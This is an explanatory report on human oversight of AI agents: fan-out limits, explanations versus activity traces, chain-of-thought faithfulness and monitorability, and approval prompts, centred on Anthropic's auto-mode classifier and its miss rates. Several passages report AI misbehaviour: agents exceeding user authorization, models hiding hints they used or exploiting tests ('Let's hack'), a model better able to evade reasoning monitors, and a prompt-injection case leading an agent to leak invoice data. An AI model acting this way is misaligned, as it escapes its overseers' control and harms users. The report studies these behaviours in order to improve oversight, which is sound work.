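*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. Transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. Results varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the added information into the main display. NASA's energy alerts did add to the flying pilot's workload. These experiments do not show how much transparency a person can use when supervising many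 agents at once.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. (They prefer the term interaction effort, because most of the work is mental and hard to time.)

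An agent that works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention takes up 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or one sixth, of a person's time. The person can therefore handle six such agents:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

A designer can increase neglect time in ways that don't help. A robot that stops at every obstacle can go unattended for longer if it drives more slowly, but it gets less done. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take long enough to cancel the benefit.

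Six is also an ideal figure, reached only if the person has no spare time and the agents ask for help one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table below, the averages are still ten minutes and two minutes, but both times vary at random, following exponential distributions as in a standard queueing model.

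| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.9 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |

With four agents, the person stays below the 70% mark. Going from six agents to eight adds little more than the work of half an agent and nearly doubles the wait.

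### Waiting for a person who hasn't noticed

An agent can also wait because nobody realizes that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent spends one minute in the queue and two minutes unnoticed, the result falls from six to three (10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1).

They measured these delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defenses. The drones already had routes and targets, and the operators had to adjust the plans as conditions changed. Each operator used one of four displays. One was a table of times, another drew the same schedule as colored timelines, and a third also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within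 30 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception.

Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36% under management by exception and by up to 67% in other conditions. Applied to the six agents above, those cuts leave just under four at best and two at worst.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The researchers counted a delay as unnoticed only when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, so the operators had attention to spare then but did not know where to direct it. A timely cue would have disrupted them little, which supports Bradshaw and colleagues' view that people need to see more.

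The display with suggestions shows that the wrong information can make things worse. Its users fixated on smoothing out the busy periods it predicted, even though fixing one conflict sometimes created another. In the harder sessions they lost track of the mission, and their drones waited in the queue about as long as those of people using the plain table. But only three people used each display, so one unusually good or bad operator could have changed the result.

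Two newer studies trace some of the original formula's error to neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If the robot can manage 10 minutes but the supervisor checks it every 5, the formula gives 5 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3.5 robots, though the robot's ability would allow 6. A supervisor who thinks it can manage 20 minutes will leave it idle. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and a model that included the supervisor's estimate did better.

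This makes it hard to derive a fan-out figure from usage data. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the median work step of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds, and that one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. These figures measure how long the agent ran, which may be longer or shorter than the time it could safely have run unwatched.

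### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If each person watched four agents, watching them all would take 7,500 people on duty at every hour of the day. The agents also made more than a billion decisions that month, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Spending one second on each decision would take about 278,000 hours, or a month's work for some 1,700 people.

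Anthropic uses software for most of this checking. One monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and in the month it blocked about 21,000 actions, or roughly one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second system that looks for problems afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The people who assigned the work may also supervise it, and Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the company's research that Anthropic measured.

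Showing and controlling agents as groups (aggregation) lets an operator check many agents at once. A display could show that 400 agents have failed at the same step since noon, and one command could pause all of them. But if ten agents out of 30,000 have each misunderstood their task, they make up only 0.03% of the total, too few to notice in an overall success rate. In experiments, Perkins (2025), *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that commanding agents in groups is necessary at large scale but reduces the operator's ability to observe and direct individual agents.

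Management by exception can reduce the cases people see to a manageable number. It works only as well as the rule that picks out the exceptions, and a count of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through. If the automated review wrongly clears one in every 1,000 flagged transcripts, it makes about 100 such mistakes a week, which is twice the number of transcripts people see.

People can check the rule by reading a random sample of what it cleared, but finding rare errors takes a large sample. If a reviewer reads 300 cleared transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence, or about 1,000 transcripts a week. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 transcripts with no errors. It is probably better to sample most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm.

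Exceptions can also arrive all at once. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that users may not know an update has changed how an agent behaves. An update that gives thousands of agents the same fault could flood reviewers with exceptions, or produce none if the monitor can't detect the fault. In either case, people need a control that stops or reverts the whole group, because they won't have time to deal with agents individually.

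### Make each look cheaper

Most ways of saving attention reduce the number of looks, but a designer can also shorten each look. Suppose a two-minute look consists of 20 seconds choosing an agent, 60 seconds working out its situation, 30 seconds deciding what to do and 10 seconds instructing it. If the agent's neglect time is 10 minutes, halving the time spent working out its situation raises the fan-out from 6 (10 ÷ 2 + 1) to 7.7 (10 ÷ 1.5 + 1). Achieving the same gain by improving the agent instead would require extending its neglect time to more than 13 minutes.

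These are the four parts into which Olsen and Goodrich divide the cost of a look, and each suggests its own savings.

When one person supervises several agents, the system can show them in turn, as a security guard's screen cycles through the cameras, but an agent in trouble may come up too late. Ranking the agents by need is better if the measure of need is sound. A measure based on lack of progress will keep returning the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that should be abandoned, and one based on movement will show the guard trees waving in the wind. The list should give the reason for each ranking and let people dismiss an agent until something changes.

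Olsen and Goodrich think that working out a robot's situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. The display should show the original assignment, what has changed since the person last looked, and the question that needs an answer, so that the person doesn't have to rely on memory. It also helps if every agent reports in the same layout. When an agent frequently revises its plans, working out its situation takes more attention, because what the person learned at the last look may no longer be true.

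When a person has to decide what to do, the agent can propose an answer, which shortens the time they spend looking if its answers are usually right and distracts them if they aren't. The agent should also show how each option would affect the other agents' work, because the drone operators' problems came partly from suggestions that solved one conflict and caused another.

People instructing an agent think about the result they want, but many interfaces make them translate it into control settings. An operator can mark off scaffolding faster by drawing a line around it than by typing coordinates.

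An agent that has a question can also keep working on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, and save minor questions so that the person can answer several at once. Grouping requests helps with approvals too, since people who get too many start to accept them without reading them.

Managers can easily use up these savings by assigning each person more agents, as the law of stretched systems predicts. In the queueing model, cutting each look to 90 seconds for someone with six agents reduces the busy time from 81% to 69% and the average wait from 2.9 minutes to 1.5. If a manager then adds two agents, the person is busy 84% of the time and the average wait rises to 2.8 minutes. To keep the benefit, an organization has to set the number of agents per person in advance and test the displays with that many running.

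## Choose between visible workings and explanations given afterwards

Designers can build an agent so that people can see its state and actions as it works, or they can provide a post-hoc explanation, which the agent or a separate tool writes after the decision. This choice determines whether a supervisor with two minutes for each agent can spend them reading a record of what the agent did or an account of why.

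Visible workings show what an agent is doing and has done and, if its rules are simple enough to read, what would have changed the result. People can sometimes see them in time to act. On Flight 006, a display of the autopilot's effort could have warned the crew before the roll, whereas an explanation afterwards could only have helped the investigators. But a record of actions seldom shows why an agent passed over an alternative. An explanation can give the reason, though that explanation may be wrong even when the decision is right.

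### One prediction viewed both ways

Many US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a computer derived from data on people's ages and past crimes. The list predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

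Suppose a judge is considering a 30-year-old with four past crimes, and uses this invented list of the same kind:

1. If the person is under 21 and has any past crimes, predict an arrest.
2. If the person is under 25 and has at least two, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three at any age, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts an arrest because of rule 3. The judge can see that one fewer crime would reverse the prediction, so the count is worth checking. The judge can also see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin says many judges may not know that.

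The company that makes COMPAS keeps its workings secret, so a judge who wants a reason for a score has to rely on an explanation, which might come from a second model that imitates the scores. If the explanation is "high risk because of age and criminal history", for example, the judge can't tell from it whether one fewer crime would change the score.

The explanation could also be false. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS's scores well even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it built such a model and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

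### When a readable model is possible

Rudin concludes that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. An explanation given afterwards can't match a complex model perfectly, she argues, because then nobody would need the complex model. If it matches 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases are in the other 10%. That is a serious flaw when the decision is about someone's bail, though a rough match may be good enough for an engineer looking for general patterns.

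Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With two inputs, about 2% will.

Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results let the team correct its data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

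Her argument is strongest for such data. No short list of rules can edit a code repository or plan a trip, so the designer of a language-model agent can't make the whole model readable. The designer can still make the agent's actions visible, but people will also want to know why it did some things and not others, as participants did in a study of a web-browsing agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026).

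### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the earlier evidence for explanations. In those experiments the software was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the software's help, but the software alone managed 87%.

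Bansal and colleagues used software that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the software got 84%. People who saw the software's suggestion and its confidence got 89%. Also highlighting the words behind each suggestion brought no further gain (88%).

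The explanations made people more likely to accept the software's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, highlighting the reasons for it lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews, perhaps because most of the software's mistakes there were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues want explanations that inform people instead of merely convincing them. They cite a medical model whose workings doctors could read. It treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, so the doctors suspected it had learned a misleading pattern.

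*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes conditions in which explanations do help. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with four possible exits. The software's suggested exit was right 80% of the time, and some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

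The highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, which are much harder to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. A written list of directions for the same route worked no better than no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, much like the rule for when looking at an agent is worthwhile. Paying people 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent also made them accept fewer wrong exits. If one suggestion in five is wrong and a check always finds the right exit, checking adds an average of 10 cents per maze at the 50-cent rate and a fifth of a cent at the 1-cent rate.

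In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But software that could detect the wall would not normally have suggested that exit. The result is more relevant when a separate check finds the fault, for example when a failed test appears beside an agent's claim that its code works.

These results are consistent with Bansal's if an explanation helps only when it makes the answer easier to check. People can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words show what influenced the software, but people still have to read the review to know whether it is positive.

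Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that language models give. They divided 125 high school graduates into five groups, and each person judged a model's answers to eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
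|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures are milder than their conclusion that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The arguments for and against look most promising, but each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgments.

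In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer. People's sense of understanding is therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

### An agent's actions and its written reasoning

*When to Intervene?* (2026) defines an agent's trace as the time-ordered record of its reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each one. Separating the reasoning from the rest helps someone overseeing the agent. The rest is an activity trace, which records only what happened, such as commands run, files changed and messages sent. The software that carries out the actions can record them without relying on what the model writes.

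A log in the agent's own words is less reliable. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent logged that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

An accurate record does not ensure that people find the mistakes in it. Twelve participants in the same study asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

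The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. People caught 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each percentage comes from about 23 judgments, and each type of summary covered different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

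In the third study, a new interface built around requirements and assumptions helped 12 people find errors faster. But their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Visible workings can therefore persuade people much as explanations do. The list of assumptions probably did best in the second study because it gave people something specific to check, as the highlighted route did in the maze.

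### What a reader can learn from written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can easily inspect that process, so researchers look for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer yes when asked if river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked if B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

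Another test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models did not always mention the hints they used. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites this work among evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record. An agent might take a figure from an outdated web page and write a calculation that arrives at the same number, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the page.

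An agent can also act against its own correct reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker-playing agent that stated its rule for when to raise. It estimated its hand's strength at 0.42, well above the threshold of about 0.22, but called the hand marginal and did not raise. Someone who read only as far as the rule would have predicted the wrong move.

Monitorability is how well someone can detect a problem by reading the reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because, as *Lie to Me* (2026) explains, reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a key factor. In a 2025 paper on monitorability, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations gave two reasons to expect written reasoning to be useful. On hard enough tasks, current models need to write down intermediate steps because the text serves as their working memory. On easier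 tasks, they often write down their intentions anyway. For instance, models that exploited a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack".

Korbak and colleagues warn that both advantages are fragile. Further training could make the reasoning harder to read, and new model designs might not need written reasoning at all. They considered recommending that developers show the reasoning to users, who could then report problems. But this could pressure developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative, so they made no recommendation. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what appears to be a summary rather than the reasoning itself.

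In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a company document that calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

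OpenAI tested Astra both with and without pushing it to evade monitoring, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI says its concerns about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It also found Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The results therefore do not show that Astra hides its intentions in everyday work.

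They do mean that a reader should be less reassured by reasoning that looks clean. Suppose one run in 100 has a serious problem, and the reasoning in the other 99 always looks clean. If the reasoning reveals 80% of the problems, about 2 in every 1,000 clean-looking runs have a serious problem. If it reveals only 40%, about 6 in 1,000 do. Alarming reasoning is still a good reason to stop and look, but clean-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

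### Choosing and combining

If a model that people can read is about as accurate as a complex one, the designer should use the readable one, especially for decisions about people's lives. Otherwise, anyone who may have to step in during the work needs to see the agent's state and actions as they happen. Explanations given afterwards are useful for questions that the record of the agent's state and actions can't answer, and the display should show who or what wrote them and when.

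When an activity trace and an explanation are both available, people should act on the trace and use the explanation to decide what to look for in it. Suppose the aquarium agent reports that annual passes would save the family $60, and explains that it compared them with daily tickets at a youth price of $25. (Both figures are illustrative.) To check the $25, the user searches the pages the agent opened and finds no youth price, so the $25 is a guess and the user shouldn't rely on the $60.

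The user can also ask the agent for the strongest reasons its answer might be wrong. That might reveal another assumption the agent made in the study, that the family did not live in Washington State. Only two of the twelve participants noticed it.

People should not rely only on an agent's explanation to decide what to check, because a persuasive one can steer them away from the problem. The designer should choose some checks in advance, such as which files the agent deleted and how much money it spent. For similar reasons, Anthropic's permission classifier ignores the agent's own prose when it evaluates an action.

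A tool can also write the explanation from the trace. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) notes that most software for analyzing traces helps developers find out why an agent failed, and proposes using the same records to explain its behavior to ordinary users. If each sentence links to a recorded step, a user can check it with one click. The explanation may still omit steps, so the user also needs access to the full record.

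## Decide which agent actions need a person's approval

An activity trace shows what an agent has already done, which is too late if it has deleted a database or emailed the wrong customer. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code normally showed one before running a command or changing a file.

Asking a person to approve every action makes their review less reliable, because people start approving without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. A person who has approved 40 harmless commands has no reason to expect the 41st to be different, and reading it takes as long as reading the first.

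### Testing whether people read the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it proposes. The 3% alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts, because careful readers would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also often reject a plan just to ask for a different one. To find out whether people read permission prompts, a researcher has to include some that they ought to refuse.

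Anthropic tested whether people approve dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

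The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a classifier (here, a language model) allows or blocks each action in the user's place. It blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since testers missed about five commands in six even early in a session.

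People also caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed. They caught six of the 116 it allowed, so having both check every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not have destroyed anything belonging to the testers. People may read more carefully when their own project is at risk. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have clicked through them quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

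A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

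### Independent evidence of approval fatigue

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The seven kinds included running destructive commands and reading secret files.

Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved its actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%, against 43% of those who did not). Heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, but they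 suggest that warning users to be careful will not do much.

Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. If so, designers should be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking for them.

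Many people have already turned off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

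*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files (some reports involved both). Reports of damage can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, but they do show that when users turn off prompts, often nothing else checks the agent's actions.

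### How the classifier works

Auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise switch the prompts off. Anthropic describes how it handles each action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own rules, except rules broad enough to allow any command, which auto mode suspends.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control, the system that stores earlier versions of the code.
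3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A quick check gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model looks again and reasons through the block rules, the exceptions and what the user asked for.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the software ends the process.

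The two-stage check saves time and money because most actions pass the quick check. On ordinary work, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the results of its actions. The agent's prose could mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, and the agent's written reasoning may not match what produced the action. Leaving out the results protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to some address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for this.

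The classifier receives the agent's actions but not its prose or the results of those actions. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic tried including the prose and results, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overreached. With the actions alone, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

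### What the March 2026 results show

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the whole system. The system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, or about 40 calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorized, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

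Auto mode may have improved between March, when it missed this 17%, and August, when it missed 11%, since Anthropic had strengthened the classifier in between. But the tests were too different to show whether it did. The August test used clearly dangerous commands, while the March cases came from agents trying to do what their users wanted, so whether an action was acceptable depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the change's history.

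The March cases also can't show how well people would have done. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

An outside test was much less favorable. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. For instance, when the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing files. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately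 chose hard cases and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. They tested the version available in April, so later changes may have fixed some of these problems.

Anthropic commissioned two other outside tests. After two weeks of work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

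The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Sort actions before asking about them

A designer can reduce the number of approval prompts by asking whether someone can undo the action, whether its effects reach beyond the agent's workspace, and how clearly the user agreed to it. For example, a user who runs a theater's website might tell an agent, "Fix the wrong date on the events page and put the fix on the test site." The table sorts some actions the agent might then propose. The example and the answers in the table are invented.

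| Proposed action | Can someone undo it? | Where are the effects? | Did the user agree? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the date in the code | Yes, from version control | Workspace | Yes | Go ahead |
| Reformat 40 other files | Yes, from version control | Workspace | No | Leave it out, or list it separately for review at the end |
| Delete a folder of photos that has no backup | No | Workspace | No | Move the folder to a trash area and report it |
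| Put the fix on the test site | Yes | A server that colleagues share | Yes, by name | Go ahead and report it |
| Put the fix on the live site | Partly, since visitors may already have seen it | Public | No, the user named the test site | Ask |
| Send the error log, with customers' names, to an outside service | No | Outside the organization | No | Block |

A designer can sometimes remove the need for a prompt by making the action reversible, as with the photos. Asking again before using the test site is unnecessary because the user has already named it. Blocking makes sense for the error log because the likely harm is permanent and the agent has other ways to finish the job. Anthropic's classifier similarly never approves sending secrets outside the organization, so a user who intends to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

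These answers depend on the situation as well as on the command. A Git command that discards uncommitted work is harmless if there is none, so the classifier now receives the repository's status before it decides. It also checks whether a destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one.

The user's consent is the hardest column to fill in, and the classifier made most of its mistakes there. A cautious rule is that a goal doesn't authorize every means of reaching it. If the user had said only "fix the events page", the agent would have to ask before using either site. This matches Wu's survey, in which 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when the instructions were ambiguous.

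Deciding whether each action needs approval separately can miss a harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem. To catch this, the system has to track where the contents of each file came from.

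### What a useful approval request contains

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

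| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

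Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, since the plausible range was from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The version that stated the consequence also did no better than the log when a violation depended on several linked steps. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than someone who sees an unsafe request once a year.

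For the live site in the invented example, a good request might read:

- **You asked for:** "put the fix on the test site".
- **The agent will:** copy the current version of the code to the live site.
- **Effect:** visitors will see the right date, and also a colleague's unfinished booking form.
- **Undo:** you can restore the old version in two minutes, but you may lose bookings made in between.
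- **Not checked:** whether the new form accepts existing bookings.
- **Choices:** use the test site, use the live site, or stop.

These facts should come from the activity trace and link back to it. Approval should cover only this version of the code, so any later change requires a new request. The line about undoing follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether people can recover from an action.

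If a person needs 33 seconds to read a detailed request, 200 a day would take almost two hours, while ten would take under six minutes. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if the system has already filtered out the routine actions.

### Why keep a person in the decision

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argued against leaving people out entirely, because risks to people rise as they hand over more control. A designer might leave them out if a classifier catches six times as many dangerous commands as they do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) accepts that current oversight works badly but attributes this to how the oversight is designed. Supervising an agent for long periods wears down the attention and skills that supervision needs. If developers then train agents on people's approvals,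 the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

The paper, first posted in August 2026, proposes that approvers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For high-stakes actions, it also suggests asking them short questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Writing down their view first should keep approvers from simply agreeing with the agent, and it leaves a record for later review.

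A permission prompt already contains the agent's recommendation, so the designer would have to ask the question before showing the prompt. In the website example, the system could ask which site the user expects to change. If the user answers "the test site", software can detect the mismatch with the command before anyone reads it.

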